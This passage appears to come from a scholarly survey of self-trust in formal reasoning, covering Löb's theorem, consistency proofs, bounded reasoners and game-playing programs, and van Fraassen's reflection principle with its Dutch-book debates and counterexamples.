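- In S4 and S5, the truth axiom supplies line 1 for every φ. The reasoner then knows every sentence, including contradictions, and by the truth axiom they are all true.
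- In KD45, consistency is enough. Since the reasoner never believes a contradiction, "if I believe a contradiction, then it is true" is a theorem. By necessitation she believes this theorem, and by Löb's theorem she believes the contradiction.
- Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann's 1988 logic combines S5 for knowledge with consistent beliefs that the reasoner always knows she has. Both parts fail, for the reasons just given.

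A defender can reply that these logics contain no such sentences, and the single-world model described earlier does show that S5 as it stands is consistent. Ahrenbach answers that human-like reasoners use such sentences, and that logicians already add them when they define common knowledge. The second point is weak. Common knowledge of φ is roughly the condition "φ, and everybody knows that this condition holds". The condition recurs there without a negation, so equations of this form always have a solution in a possible-worlds model. L recurs in the "if" part of a conditional, where a solution may not exist.

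The first point is better. Donald Perlis had argued similarly in *Languages with Self Reference II* (1988) that the apparent advantage of operators over predicates disappears once a language can express self-reference and substitution. An ordinary remark on the island can have the same effect. Suppose an islander tells a KD45 reasoner, "You will never believe that I am a knight." If she believes that he is either a knight or a knave, and so that he is a knight exactly if his remark is true, her beliefs become contradictory. She can stay consistent only if she does not believe the rules of the island, however good her evidence for them.

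Ahrenbach's two replacement logics drop positive and negative introspection for both knowledge and belief. One instead requires that if the reasoner believes φ, she does not believe that she fails to know φ. The other requires only that if she believes φ, she does not know that she fails to know it. Löb's theorem no longer follows. But both logics keep the truth axiom and necessitation for knowledge, which are enough to produce the knower paradox once there is a sentence D equivalent to "I do not know D" (L with a contradiction for φ). Adding the self-referential sentences therefore makes both replacements inconsistent too. This argument does not apply to belief, since beliefs need not be true, but for knowledge, giving up introspection is not enough to avoid inconsistency.

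### Weaker systems and stronger ones

Löb's theorem concerns the soundness of all of a system's axioms taken together. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, and for any finite selection of them it can prove the soundness schema, "if these axioms prove φ, then φ". This works because it can define truth for sentences up to any given level of complexity, although by Tarski's theorem it cannot define truth for all of its sentences at once. Every proof uses finitely many axioms, so each theorem the π program lists comes from a selection whose soundness Peano arithmetic can prove, but no single proof covers every selection.

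A reasoner can also move to a stronger system. Alan Turing in 1939 and Solomon Feferman in 1962 studied sequences that start from a theory such as Peano arithmetic and repeatedly add either the claim that the previous theory is consistent or that theory's soundness schema. After infinitely many steps, the next theory combines all the earlier ones, and the sequence continues from there. Each theory proves the consistency of the earlier ones but not its own, even the first combined theory, which contains a consistency statement for every finite stage.

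Turing proved that for any true claim that all numbers pass a mechanical check, one of these sequences proves it just past the first infinite stage. Feferman used a strong form of the soundness schema and obtained every truth of arithmetic. However, the infinite stages depend on programs that list their axioms, and different programs for the same stage can give different theorems. Turing chose the program to suit the truth being proved, so someone would need to know that truth already to be sure the program was suitable. No algorithm can pick out the suitable programs in general. Someone who accepts a theory may well find the next one reasonable, but her reason for accepting the next one is not a theorem of the theory she starts from.

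### Proofs of limited length

The limitation does not apply to individual proofs. For any particular number n, Peano arithmetic proves "if n is the number of a proof of φ, then φ". If n is such a number, the system can prove φ, and the conditional follows. If n is not, the system can prove that it is not, and the conditional again follows. By checking every string of at most k symbols in the same way, the system can also prove, for any fixed k, that if φ has a proof of at most k symbols, then φ.

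This exhaustive method takes a lot of computation, since the number of strings grows exponentially with k, and it would find any short proof of φ along the way. Consistency up to a given length is easier to establish. Grobner reports that Pavel Pudlák's 1986 work yields, for both Peano arithmetic and standard set theory, proofs that no contradiction has a proof of length at most k, and that the length of these proofs grows only as a fixed power of k. The π program could therefore rule out a contradiction among its proofs up to some length without searching through all of them.

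Löb's theorem also has a version for bounded reasoners, which Critch (2016) proved in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Let p(k) be a claim about the number k. Suppose the system proves that, for all large enough k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. The system then proves p(k) for all large enough k, provided that f grows fast enough. Letting f(k) = k is more than enough. The argument follows the ten lines above, with a limit on the length of each proof. The general part of the reasoning has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k mostly requires writing k down, which takes about log k digits. The necessary proofs therefore fit within the limit when k is large.

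This is compatible with the trust in short proofs described above. For each k, Peano arithmetic has a separate proof that no contradiction has a proof of at most k symbols. The bounded theorem concerns a single proof that covers all large k at once, and a consistent system has no such proof ruling out contradictions.

Critch applied the theorem to games between programs that can read each other's code. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Consider a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate. For large k, it cooperates with a copy of itself, without needing an endless chain of proofs about what each copy can prove. The program's code guarantees that if there is a short enough proof that both cooperate, both will cooperate,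 and the bounded theorem turns this guarantee into a proof that they do. As with the patient and the cure, this conditional is harmless because finding the proof causes the cooperation it predicts. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalises the theory of such programs in the proof-checking language Lean.

### Has Peano arithmetic proved its own consistency after all?

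Artemov (2026) argues in *Provability of Consistency* that Gödel's theorem does not rule out Hilbert's aim, because the two concern different claims. Gödel's consistency sentence is the claim that no x is the number of a proof of 0 = 1. In nonstandard models of arithmetic, x also ranges over extra "numbers" that do not correspond to any real proof. Hilbert was concerned only with real proofs, which have ordinary numerals. Artemov therefore represents consistency as an infinite series of sentences, one for each ordinary numeral n, stating that n is not the number of a proof of 0 = 1.

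To prove such a series, Artemov requires a program, called a selector, that takes any n and outputs a proof of the nth sentence, and a single proof in Peano arithmetic that the selector always succeeds. Artemov's selector finds the most complex line in a derivation, then uses a definition of truth for sentences up to that complexity to show, line by line, that everything in the derivation is true. Since 0 = 1 is not true, the derivation does not end in 0 = 1.

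The difficulty is that a much simpler selector also works. Grobner gives one for any theory with a modest amount of arithmetic. Given n, the program checks whether n is the number of a proof of 0 = 1. If it is not, the check itself becomes the required proof that it is not. If it is, the theory proves everything, so the program can extend the contradiction to a proof of the same sentence, even though that sentence is now false. The theory can prove that this program always succeeds, even if nothing in the theory gives a reason to think it is consistent. In 2019, Richard Kimberly Heck similarly objected that even Peano arithmetic with 0 = 1 as an extra axiom satisfies a related definition of consistency. Artemov replied in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019) that this definition was not the actual proposal.

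Artemov now excludes the trivial selector by requiring that a selector come from a genuine mathematical argument for consistency, and points out that Gödel's approach needs a similar judgment. Rosser devised an altered provability formula for which many systems can prove "consistency", but logicians dismiss this result because the resulting statement does not express what they mean by consistency. The comparison is fair, but the decisive judgment still comes from outside the system. Even with a selector, Peano arithmetic proves only that, for every n, there is a proof that n is not the number of a proof of 0 = 1. It would need the soundness schema to conclude that no n is such a number.

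*Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby 2025) shows where this gap lies. The selector has to draw on more and more axioms. If one finite set were enough for all its proofs, Peano arithmetic could prove that set sound and close the gap, which would contradict Gödel's theorem. Peano arithmetic also cannot use this method to establish the consistency of a theory that adds Gödel's consistency sentence. Artemov's selector gives the π program a proof, for any given derivation, that the derivation does not end in a contradiction, but it does not entitle the program to accept a theorem before seeing the proof.

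### Acting on proofs one has not seen

That entitlement matters in examples Weaver adapts from work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. A machine is allowed to take a certain action only after proving a sentence A. It builds an assistant that reasons in the same system, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine now knows that A is provable, but it cannot conclude A without going through the proof itself. The same problem arises if the machine knows a procedure that would generate a proof of A, but the proof is too long ever to write out.

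Weaver shows that letting the machine act on □A ("A is provable") as well as on A is not enough, because the machine might prove "A or □A" without proving either half. Removing every box from its theorems would go too far, because the result can be false. Peano arithmetic proves that if it can prove its own consistency, it can prove 0 = 1. Without the boxes, this theorem becomes "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

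Weaver instead adds a predicate for being assertible, meaning that a sentence has a perfect justification of some kind, not necessarily a proof in a particular system. Under one axiom scheme, if A, then A is assertible. The system omits the converse and the law of excluded middle for statements about assertibility, since either would bring back a paradox. It proves that all its theorems and its own consistency are assertible. If the arithmetical axioms it starts from are true, it never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. The designer adds a rule that whenever A permits an action, "A is assertible" permits it too. This resolves the examples, although machines that build successors free to act on their own require further techniques.

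The system still does not prove the soundness schema, because it cannot infer A from "A is assertible". The new axioms also do little to restrict which sentences count as assertible. Weaver notes that they can all hold even if every sentence does, including 0 = 1. If the original axioms are those of Peano arithmetic plus the false claim that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, the system is consistent but proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. The machine's permission to act on unseen proofs is therefore only as well justified as the designer's belief that the original axioms are true.

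### Replacing proof with high credence

Credences offer another way around the theorem. In *Probabilistic Löb theorem*, Armstrong (2013) replaced "I can prove φ" with "my credence in φ is at least 1 − ε". With ε = 0.1, the question is whether a reasoner must be certain of φ if she is certain that φ is true whenever her credence in it is at least 0.9.

The standard proof does not carry over, because small shortfalls in credence accumulate. Distribution introduces some of them, since a reasoner with a credence of 0.9 in an implication and 0.9 in its first half may have a credence as low as 0.8 in its second half. Approximate introspection adds more. Under the 2013 schema of Christiano and colleagues, someone whose credence in L is exactly 0.9 is certain that it is above 0.89, but need not be certain that it is at least 0.9. By line 6, the proof can establish only a credence somewhat below the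 threshold, and line 1 does not apply to such credences.

No other proof can succeed for reasoners who satisfy that schema. Suppose one of them has a credence of 0.1 in some φ that her axioms neither prove nor refute. She is certain that her credence is below 0.9, so she is certain of "if my credence in φ is at least 0.9, then φ", because the "if" part is false. But she is far from certain of φ.

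If her credence in φ is at least 0.9, her credence in the conditional is at least as high, because φ implies it. So she gives every instance of this probabilistic soundness schema a credence of at least 0.9, whereas a consistent proof system proves only the instances whose conclusions it already proves. Her trust is limited to her present credences, and for sentences she doubts, it holds only because she knows that she doubts them.

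### Being accurate and being trusted

Löb's theorem does not prevent someone else from trusting a system. Set theorists can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound, and most mathematicians believe it without asking for a proof. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, study what follows from this difference between a system and the people who trust it. They consider an AI system that answers questions of some kind or says "don't know", and they define three properties:

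- The system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- A group of people trusts the system if its members assume that the system is accurate. They can be wrong about this, and a system can be accurate without anyone trusting it.
- The system reasons at human level if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system solves that problem with a probability above zero.

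Their main theorem is that no system has all three properties. In the simplest version, the system A always halts, and it checks whether programs are well-behaved, meaning that they halt on every input. A test program, built like the contrarian program described earlier, runs A on the test program's own code, loops forever if A outputs "well-behaved", and otherwise halts at once.

If A answered "well-behaved", that answer would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never gives it, so the test program stops and is well-behaved. Anyone who trusts A can follow this argument to the same conclusion. A can never give that answer, so it does not reason at human level.

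The full proof does not assume that A always finishes or behaves the same way each time, so the test program receives another program P and a supposed record of A judging P. If the record is valid and ends in "well-behaved", the test program runs P on the same input and returns a different output. Otherwise it stops. An accurate A certifies only programs that halt, so the test program always halts. But if A ever certified the test program, someone could give the test program its own code and the record of that verdict, and its output would have to differ from itself.

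Time limits do not remove the problem. For any number of steps T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program for which people who trust A can give a short proof that it does not halt within T steps. A itself has to answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost T steps. They also prove a version for systems that give probabilities instead of definite answers.

"Provably correct" here means correct by a human proof that assumes A is accurate. A could follow the same reasoning as far as "if I am accurate, the test program is well-behaved". If it then assumed its own accuracy and announced that the test program is well-behaved, the program would loop forever and the announcement would be false. A new system with A's accuracy as an extra premise could handle this test program correctly, but another test program would defeat the new system. As in the sequences of Turing and Feferman, each system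 can certify the one before it but not itself.

The theorem therefore doesn't show that people have a general advantage over machines. Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish it from the arguments of J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose, who held that humans can see mathematical truths that no machine can establish. A common objection is that humans cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound either. Panigrahy and Sharan also acknowledge that their result concerns worst cases, and that an accurate and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

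## Trust in one's future degrees of belief

In *Belief and the Will* (1984), Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for credences that resembles the soundness schema for proofs, since it connects a reasoner's later conclusions with the truth. Suppose someone learns that by tomorrow she will be 80% confident of rain at the weekend, and learns nothing about why. Under van Fraassen's rule, she should be 80% confident now. His reflection principle requires, for every sentence φ and every number r, that

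$$P_0(\varphi \mid P_1(\varphi) = r) = r.$$

Here $P_0$ is her credence today, $P_1$ is her credence at some later time, and the bar means "given that". Her credence in φ given ψ is her credence in "φ and ψ" divided by her credence in ψ, so it is defined only when her credence in ψ is above zero. The principle therefore applies only to values of r that she thinks her later credence has some chance of taking.

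### Learning from a barometer

Suppose she will read a barometer tomorrow and revise her credences by conditioning, which means her new credence in any sentence will be her old credence in it given the reading. Her credences today are as follows.

| Reading | Credence that the barometer will show it | Credence in rain given the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Steady | 0.4 | 0.3 |
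| Rising | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Her present credence in rain is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.5. If she is certain of the numbers in the table and that she will condition on the true reading, she knows that tomorrow's credence will be 0.3 if and only if the barometer is steady or rising. Her credence in rain given "steady or rising" is (0.12 + 0.06) / 0.6 = 0.3, as the reflection principle requires. The general proof works the same way. If a piece of evidence would lead her to credence r in φ, her present credence in φ given that evidence is already r. Her present credence in φ given that her future credence will be r is an average of these conditional credences, so it is also r.

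*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) sets out the assumptions behind this proof. The reasoner must be certain of her own conditional credences, or she could not tell which readings would lead her to 0.3. She must also be certain that she will condition on her evidence and that this evidence will be true; it isn't enough for both to be the case. Self-knowledge thus helps to establish self-trust here, whereas it helps to rule it out in the proof of Löb's theorem. Briggs credits Jonathan Weisberg with showing in 2007 that van Fraassen, in his own derivation, confused the opinions a person might actually arrive at with those she thinks she might arrive at.

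A weaker rule follows from the principle if she is sure that she will have some definite credence in φ later. Her present credence must then equal her expected future credence:

$$P_0(\varphi) = \sum_r r \cdot P_0(P_1(\varphi) = r).$$

In the barometer example, 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5. This rule allows her to expect her credence to change, but not to expect it to rise or fall on average. Someone can satisfy the rule and still violate the reflection principle. Suppose she thinks her credence in φ tomorrow is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, but she expects to be overconfident, so her present credence in φ is 0.8 conditional on the first case and 0.2 conditional on the second. She satisfies the rule because her present credence and her expected future credence are both 0.5, but she violates the reflection principle, which requires the conditional credences to be 0.9 and 0.1.

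The assumptions of the proof cannot all hold for every sentence. Suppose the student in the earlier example will pass her exam if and only if her credence tomorrow that she will pass is below 1/2. Her credence today that she will pass, conditional on tomorrow's credence being 0.3, is then 1, but the principle requires it to be 0.3. So if she is certain that her passing depends on tomorrow's credence in this way, and thinks that credence might be 0.3, she can't also be certain that she will arrive at it by conditioning on true evidence.

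The proof also doesn't apply to a reasoner who learns by calculating, because it assumes that credences obey the laws of probability, and the π program's credence of 0.1 already breaks them. Trusting the program's later credences therefore requires a different argument. Garrabrant and colleagues give one by proving a theorem of the same form for their logical inductor.

### A loss whatever happens

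Van Fraassen first defended the principle with a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person considers individually fair but that together guarantee her a loss. The argument assumes that someone with a credence of 0.5 in rain considers 50 cents a fair price for buying or selling a ticket that pays $1 if it rains.

Suppose a reasoner's credence in rain is 0.5 and she is certain it will fall to 0.3 by tomorrow. Today a bookmaker sells her a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if it rains, and tomorrow he buys it back for 30 cents. She loses 20 cents whether or not it rains.

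If she is unsure whether her credence will fall, the bookmaker needs one more bet. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.4 chance that it will fall to 0.3, and that her credence in rain given such a fall is still 0.5. Today she buys a rain ticket for 50 cents, which the bookmaker will refund if her credence does not fall to 0.3. She also buys a ticket that pays 20 cents if it does fall to 0.3, for which she considers 0.4 × 20 = 8 cents a fair price. If her credence falls, she sells the rain ticket back tomorrow for 30 cents.

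| Her gain or loss | Credence falls, rain | Credence falls, no rain | Credence does not fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain ticket bought today | +50¢ | −50¢ | 0 |
| Ticket on her credence | +12¢ | +12¢ | −8¢ |
| Rain ticket sold tomorrow | −70¢ | +30¢ | no sale |
| Total | −8¢ | −8¢ | −8¢ |

The bookmaker can arrange this without knowing more about the weather than the reasoner does, so the loss seems to reveal a fault in the reasoner's credences. Briggs reports that Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher objected that the reasoner would see the trap and refuse the first bets, and that Brian Skyrms gave them a compelling answer. David Christensen made a more basic objection. If two friends have credences of 0.5 and 0.3 in rain, a bookmaker can sell one of them a ticket that pays $1 if it rains for 50 cents, and buy the same kind of ticket from the other for 30. Together the friends lose 20 cents, but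 neither is irrational, because people may disagree. Christensen held that a person may likewise disagree with her later self.

Briggs thinks that a person's beliefs over time should fit together better than those of two strangers, or the person could not plan. Dismissing every Dutch book that uses bets at different times would also mean dismissing David Lewis's argument for conditioning, which is of this kind. *Diachronic Dutch Books* discusses whether the unwelcome result about the reflection principle should make us distrust Lewis's argument too.

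To keep Lewis's argument and reject van Fraassen's, Briggs distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt. A person who believes both A and not-A is incoherent, since no possible world makes both beliefs true. A person who believes *that* she believes both is doubting herself. She must be wrong about something, but what she believes is possible. Briggs tests bets by holding fixed the ones a person actually makes and asking how they would turn out in other possible worlds, including worlds where her credences are different. Suppose her credence in rain stays at 0.5, so she loses 8 cents on the two bets she made today. In a world where her credence fell and it rained, the same two bets would have won her 62 cents. Her bets lose in the actual world only because of a fact about her own mind, so they show self-doubt.

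A reasoner who fails to condition on the barometer reading does worse on this test because her bets lose in every world consistent with the reading she has learned. But this result depends on excluding worlds that are inconsistent with her evidence while including worlds where her credences differ from what she thinks they are. Someone who counts her credences as part of her evidence has no reason to treat the two kinds of world differently.

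Two other accounts reach the same verdict on the reflection principle without Briggs's test. Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, counts a set of bets as proof of incoherence only if it would lose under every interpretation of the claims involved, just as an inconsistent set of sentences cannot be true under any interpretation. The argument for the laws of probability passes this test, but the one for the reflection principle fails because the loss disappears if we read "my credence will be 0.3" as a claim about, say, the wind. Mahtani leaves open whether the argument for conditioning passes. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) argues that van Fraassen's argument relies on dubious assumptions of infallibility, and that without them a person who violates the principle faces no sure loss as long as she obeys the laws of probability and conditions on her evidence.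 On that account, people who update in any other way still face a sure loss.

So the bets show that a person who violates the principle thinks she may revise her credences in a way she does not now endorse, but not that the fault lies in her present credence.

### Spaghetti, a drug and a journey

A person's present credence is sometimes plainly better than her future one. William Talbott imagined someone eating spaghetti for dinner. She will later forget what she ate but still know that she has spaghetti on about 10% of evenings, so her credence that she had it tonight will be 0.1. The reflection principle requires her credence to be 0.1 now, while she is looking at her plate. A bookmaker could sell her a ticket for 99 cents that pays $1 if she has spaghetti tonight, then buy it back for 10 cents once she has forgotten. She would lose 89 cents, which gives her a reason to avoid the bookmaker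 but not to doubt that she is eating spaghetti.

Christensen's case involves a drug called LSQ, which makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you become certain that someone will give you LSQ this afternoon, you know that you will be 99% confident this evening that you can fly, so the principle requires you to be 99% confident now. But taking LSQ is not evidence that you can fly.

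These two future selves have lost information or good judgment. The traveller in a case by Frank Arntzenius need not lose either. Monks toss a coin to decide whether she travels to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by sea, they will replace her memories of the voyage with memories of mountains. The coin lands heads, and she walks through the mountains, certain of where she is. When she arrives, nobody will have tampered with her, and her memories will be genuine. But she would have had the same memories if she had gone by sea, so she will be only 50% confident that she came by the mountains, and rightly so. While she is on the path, she should still trust what she sees.

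### Van Fraassen's defence

By the time of *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), van Fraassen still defended the principle but no longer wanted to rest it on betting. His new argument concerns a weather forecaster who issues a forecast at six in the evening and updates it by eight the next morning. Suppose the evening forecast gives a 50% chance of rain, but the forecaster's own training manual will lead to a morning figure below 20% whatever data comes in overnight. The evening forecast is then a poor estimate of the morning one, and the forecaster should revise the procedure.

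Van Fraassen concluded that a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may come to have. This weaker rule also covers people with imprecise credences. He derived the original principle from it for people who have exact credences and know what they are. The diner and the drug-taker violate even the weaker rule, so he had to explain them in other ways.

He responds to the problem of forgetting by saying that a person asked whether she ate a certain food on a day long ago should say how often she ate it, and have no definite credence about that day. A completely vague opinion covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so it cannot conflict with what she believes now. This seems too strict, because if she remembers that she ate spaghetti on 10% of evenings and nothing else relevant, a credence of 0.1 is a reasonable estimate, and she would need it if she had to bet.

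Van Fraassen answers the objection about drugs by saying that their effects may not count as opinions at all. The principle does not apply to a time when a person expects to be dead, and he treats severe disability similarly, as when someone repeats what a hypnotist has planted. He acknowledges a continuum of harder cases, such as a diner who is sure she can drive home after several glasses of wine.

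For cases in between, van Fraassen appeals to integrity. Suppose a scientist discovers that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism, and that his own diet will have this deficiency for five years. Van Fraassen thinks the scientist should not simply predict that he will become a materialist. He should commit himself to changing his mind only for good reasons, and discount any new sympathy for materialism that he notices. If the deficiency also destroys his ability to do this, his later state is a disability and the principle does not cover it.

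The appeal to integrity works best when a person can correct for an influence she knows about. It is less convincing as a general defence, because someone can sincerely resolve to reason well and still have good evidence that people in her position usually fail. As Briggs points out in discussing a related defence, the counterexamples require only that she give some credence to failing, and it is hard to see why admitting that she is fallible would be a mistake.

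### Correcting for expected errors

Briggs instead limits the principle to people who are certain that they will condition on their evidence and that this evidence will be true. The barometer argument then proves the restricted principle. LSQ breaks one condition or the other. The drug may make people misjudge their evidence, or it may convince them of falsehoods that would support the belief that they can fly. The diner and the traveller both expect their credence to end up lower than it would if they conditioned on everything they had learned, so the principle does not apply to them either.

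Hardly anyone is certain of reasoning perfectly in future, so Briggs adds a version for everybody else:

$$P_0(\varphi \mid P_1(\varphi) = r) = r - D_r.$$

$D_r$ is how much she expects r to exceed the credence that her later evidence would support, given that her later credence is r. The equation follows from the laws of probability, and it lets her calculate a conditional credence from quantities she may find easier to estimate.

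Briggs applies this principle to an example of Maher's. You are 90% sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed, and otherwise he is guessing. He is so eloquent that you will become certain of whatever he reports. If he reports heads, the chance that he is right is 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, so $D_1$ is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. Your present credence in heads, conditional on your becoming certain of heads, should therefore be 0.95. In a simple version of the LSQ case, where no evidence you might get could support a high credence in flying, $D_{0.99}$ is 0.99 minus your present credence. Learning that you will be 99% confident then does not change your present credence.

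Luc Bovens describes a case that tests how much trust the qualified principle still requires. A scientist at a small-town university believes she has made a groundbreaking discovery, but she also knows that most scientists like her come to doubt their discoveries within three months, for good reasons. Bovens thought she should stand by her hypothesis until contrary evidence arrives. Briggs replies that if she expects to get true evidence that isn't misleading, and to judge it well, then given that her credence will fall to 0.01, it should be 0.01 now. Briggs seems right, because if good evidence has refuted most discoveries like hers, that record already counts against her own.

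The cases suggest that rationality is neither quite sufficient nor quite necessary for a future self to deserve trust. Talbott's diner may be perfectly rational when she has forgotten her dinner, but she will know less about it than she does now. Someone who believes Persi too readily is not fully rational, but her later credence is still a useful guide once she subtracts 0.05. A person deciding whether to trust her later credence needs an opinion about how it will come about and how much information it will reflect. The same is true when she decides whether to trust a doctor who is about to see her test results. Her future self differs from the doctor mainly in that it will usually have all her present information as well. When it won't, her earlier self may be the better authority, so *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn 2023) adds a backward-looking principle to van Fraassen's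 forward-looking one.

### Three positions of a clock hand

Briggs's proof still requires the reasoner to be certain of her own credences. Building on work by Williamson and Christensen, Elga (2013) showed how important this requirement is. *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle* gives Williamson's unmarked clock a minute hand that jumps from one minute to the next. The hand is at 12:17, but the viewer's eyesight is imprecise, and we can suppose that her rational credence is 1/3 in each of 12:16, 12:17 and 12:18. (Elga leaves 1% for other times.) If the hand had been at 12:16, her rational credence would have been 1/3 in each of 12:15, 12:16 and 12:17, and the same pattern holds for every other position of the hand.

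Suppose she responds rationally and knows all this about her eyesight. Her credences depend on where the hand is, which she doesn't know, so she doesn't know what her credences are. Let φ be "the hand is at 12:16 or 12:18".

| Position of the hand | Her credence in φ | Is φ true? |
|---|---|---|
| 12:16 | 1/3 | Yes |
| 12:17 | 2/3 | No |
| 12:18 | 1/3 | Yes |

Given that her credence in φ is 2/3, the hand must be at 12:17, so φ is false and her conditional credence in it is 0. Given that her credence is 1/3, φ is true and her conditional credence is 1. The reflection principle requires these conditional credences to be 2/3 and 1/3. If the clock has stopped and she keeps looking at it, the same calculation applies to her credences a minute from now. Even the rule that her credence should equal her expected credence fails, because her expected credence in φ is (1/3 + 2/3 + 1/3) / 3 = 4/9 and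 her actual credence is 2/3.

The conflict does not depend on clocks. Let p be a complete assignment of credences that she thinks she may have later. Given that p will be her assignment, she is certain that it will be. If her credences given this must match p on every sentence, p must also give credence 1 to the sentence that p is her later assignment. So she can satisfy the principle for whole assignments only if she is certain that her later self will be certain of its own credences. Elga's proof has the same form but concerns the credences that it is rational to have.

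Elga argues that it is often unreasonable to be certain that one's degrees of belief are the rational ones. In one example, ground control warns a pilot that there is a 99% chance that his air will soon be short of oxygen. The shortage would slightly distort his degrees of belief while everything still seemed fine to him. His air in fact stays normal, but until he learns this, he would be overconfident if he were certain that his degrees of belief were the rational ones.

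McCutcheon (2018), in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, objects that Christensen and Elga ignore the fact that ideal reasoners make only random errors, not systematic ones. If the clock gave the viewer an impression that was off by a minute at random, and she knew exactly which impression she had, she could condition on it and the barometer argument would apply. This reopens the dispute about whether someone in a particular internal state is in a position to know that she is in it. The objection is less effective against the pilot case, because the pilot doubts whether he is reasoning well, not what he has seen.

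### Elga's revision

Elga's remedy starts from a panel of three supposed experts called Cassandra, Merlin and Sherlock. You don't know which of them is the true expert. Given that it is Sherlock, you should not simply adopt Sherlock's credences, because he may himself be unsure who the true expert is, and you would be taking that for granted. You should adopt the credences that Sherlock would have if he learned it too. For a future self, the revised rule is

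$$P_0(\varphi \mid P_1 = p) = p(\varphi \mid P_1 = p).$$

If p assigns probability 1 to the claim that p describes her credences, the condition on the right makes no difference and the rule agrees with van Fraassen's. The clock no longer causes a problem, because given that the viewer has the credences that go with 12:17, the hand is at 12:17, and both sides of the equation are 0.

But the clock example also shows that this rule is weak. The viewer's credence in φ is high only when φ is false, and low when φ is true, so anyone who knows how her vision works should treat her opinion about φ as evidence for the opposite. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) objects that rules like Elga's allow a person to defer to someone she regards as an anti-expert in this way.

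### Trust without matching

They propose a principle that is weaker than van Fraassen's but excludes anti-experts. Dorst had suggested a version for single sentences in 2020. For every sentence φ and every threshold t,

$$P_0(\varphi \mid P_1(\varphi) \ge t) \ge t.$$

Given that a reasoner will be at least 70% confident of φ, she must now be at least 70% confident of it, but she may be more confident. This freedom matters because someone who learns what a modest expert thinks may learn something the expert does not know.

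Equal thirds on the long dial fail the new test, because the viewer's credence in φ is at least 2/3 only when the hand is at 12:17, and the credence in φ given that position is 0. A simpler clock has a hand that can only be at 12:16, 12:17 or 12:18, and a viewer with better eyesight gives 0.6 to the true position and 0.2 to each of the others. A bystander who cannot see the clock gives each position 1/3. Given that the viewer's credence in 12:17 is 0.6, the bystander can be certain that the hand is at 12:17. This violates van Fraassen's principle, which requires a credence of 0.6, but satisfies the threshold form, since 1 is at least 0.6. The other sentences about the hand also satisfy the threshold form.

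The threshold form has consequences for betting. Suppose the viewer is offered a ticket for t dollars that pays $1 if φ is true, and she buys it if her credence in φ is at least t. If the threshold form holds, then given that she buys, the bystander's credence in φ is at least t, and he expects her to break even or better. Given that she declines, her credence in not-φ is above 1 − t. By the same principle, his is at least 1 − t, so he expects no profit from buying. He therefore expects to do at least as well by letting her decide as by always buying or never buying. If the threshold form fails for some t, she will buy at that price in circumstances where he expects a loss, and he would do better never to buy at that price.

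On the simpler clock, suppose the ticket costs 50 cents and pays $1 if the hand is at 12:17. The bystander would decline it, since his credence that it will pay is 1/3. The viewer buys it only when she would win, so he expects her to gain 50 cents a third of the time, or about 17 cents on average. On the long dial, suppose the ticket pays $1 if φ is true. The bystander knows that the hand is at one of the three central positions, but the viewer doesn't. He would buy the ticket himself and expect to gain about 17 cents. If he let the viewer decide, she would buy only at 12:17, where the ticket is worthless, and he would expect to lose about 17 cents.

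Many decisions involve several options with many possible payoffs, so Dorst and colleagues extend the condition from sentences to quantities. One person totally trusts another if, for every quantity and every threshold t, her estimate of the quantity is at least t given that the other's estimate is at least t. They prove that she totally trusts the other person exactly when, for every decision, she prefers to let the other's opinions settle it instead of her own, or is indifferent.

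Dorst and colleagues also prove that total trust is equivalent to always expecting the other's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own. The two clocks illustrate this, with error again measured by squared distance. On the simpler clock, the bystander expects his own error about whether the hand is at 12:17 to be about 0.22 and the viewer's to be 0.08. On the long dial, he again expects his own error about φ to be about 0.22, but he expects hers to be 0.44. If we replace the viewer with a later self, this accuracy condition is close to the original demand for self-trust.

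Total trust is easier to satisfy than van Fraassen's principle, even when the other person knows her own credences exactly. *Local Trust* describes Alice, who is slightly overconfident when she is 75% sure. Someone who knows this would not match her credence, but may still prefer to let her decide before hearing what it is, whatever the payoffs. This is possible if Alice is reliable enough when she is more than 75% sure, because if she would buy a bet at a given price when 75% sure, she would also buy it when more confident. The post also allows trust to be limited to particular questions. Talbott's diner can leave most of her future decisions to her later self and still refuse to let that self bet on what she ate tonight.

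## How a logical inductor trusts its future beliefs

A logical inductor, the program whose credences no efficient betting strategy can exploit without limit, has approximate self-knowledge. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the gap between its current credence in a sentence and its own estimate of that credence tends to 0. If the estimates stayed wrong, an efficient strategy could keep winning bets about the inductor's credences. To trust its future credences, it must also expect them to be a good guide to the truth. The barometer argument for the reflection principle does not show that it will expect this, because the argument requires credences that obey the laws of probability, and a logical inductor's credences may not.

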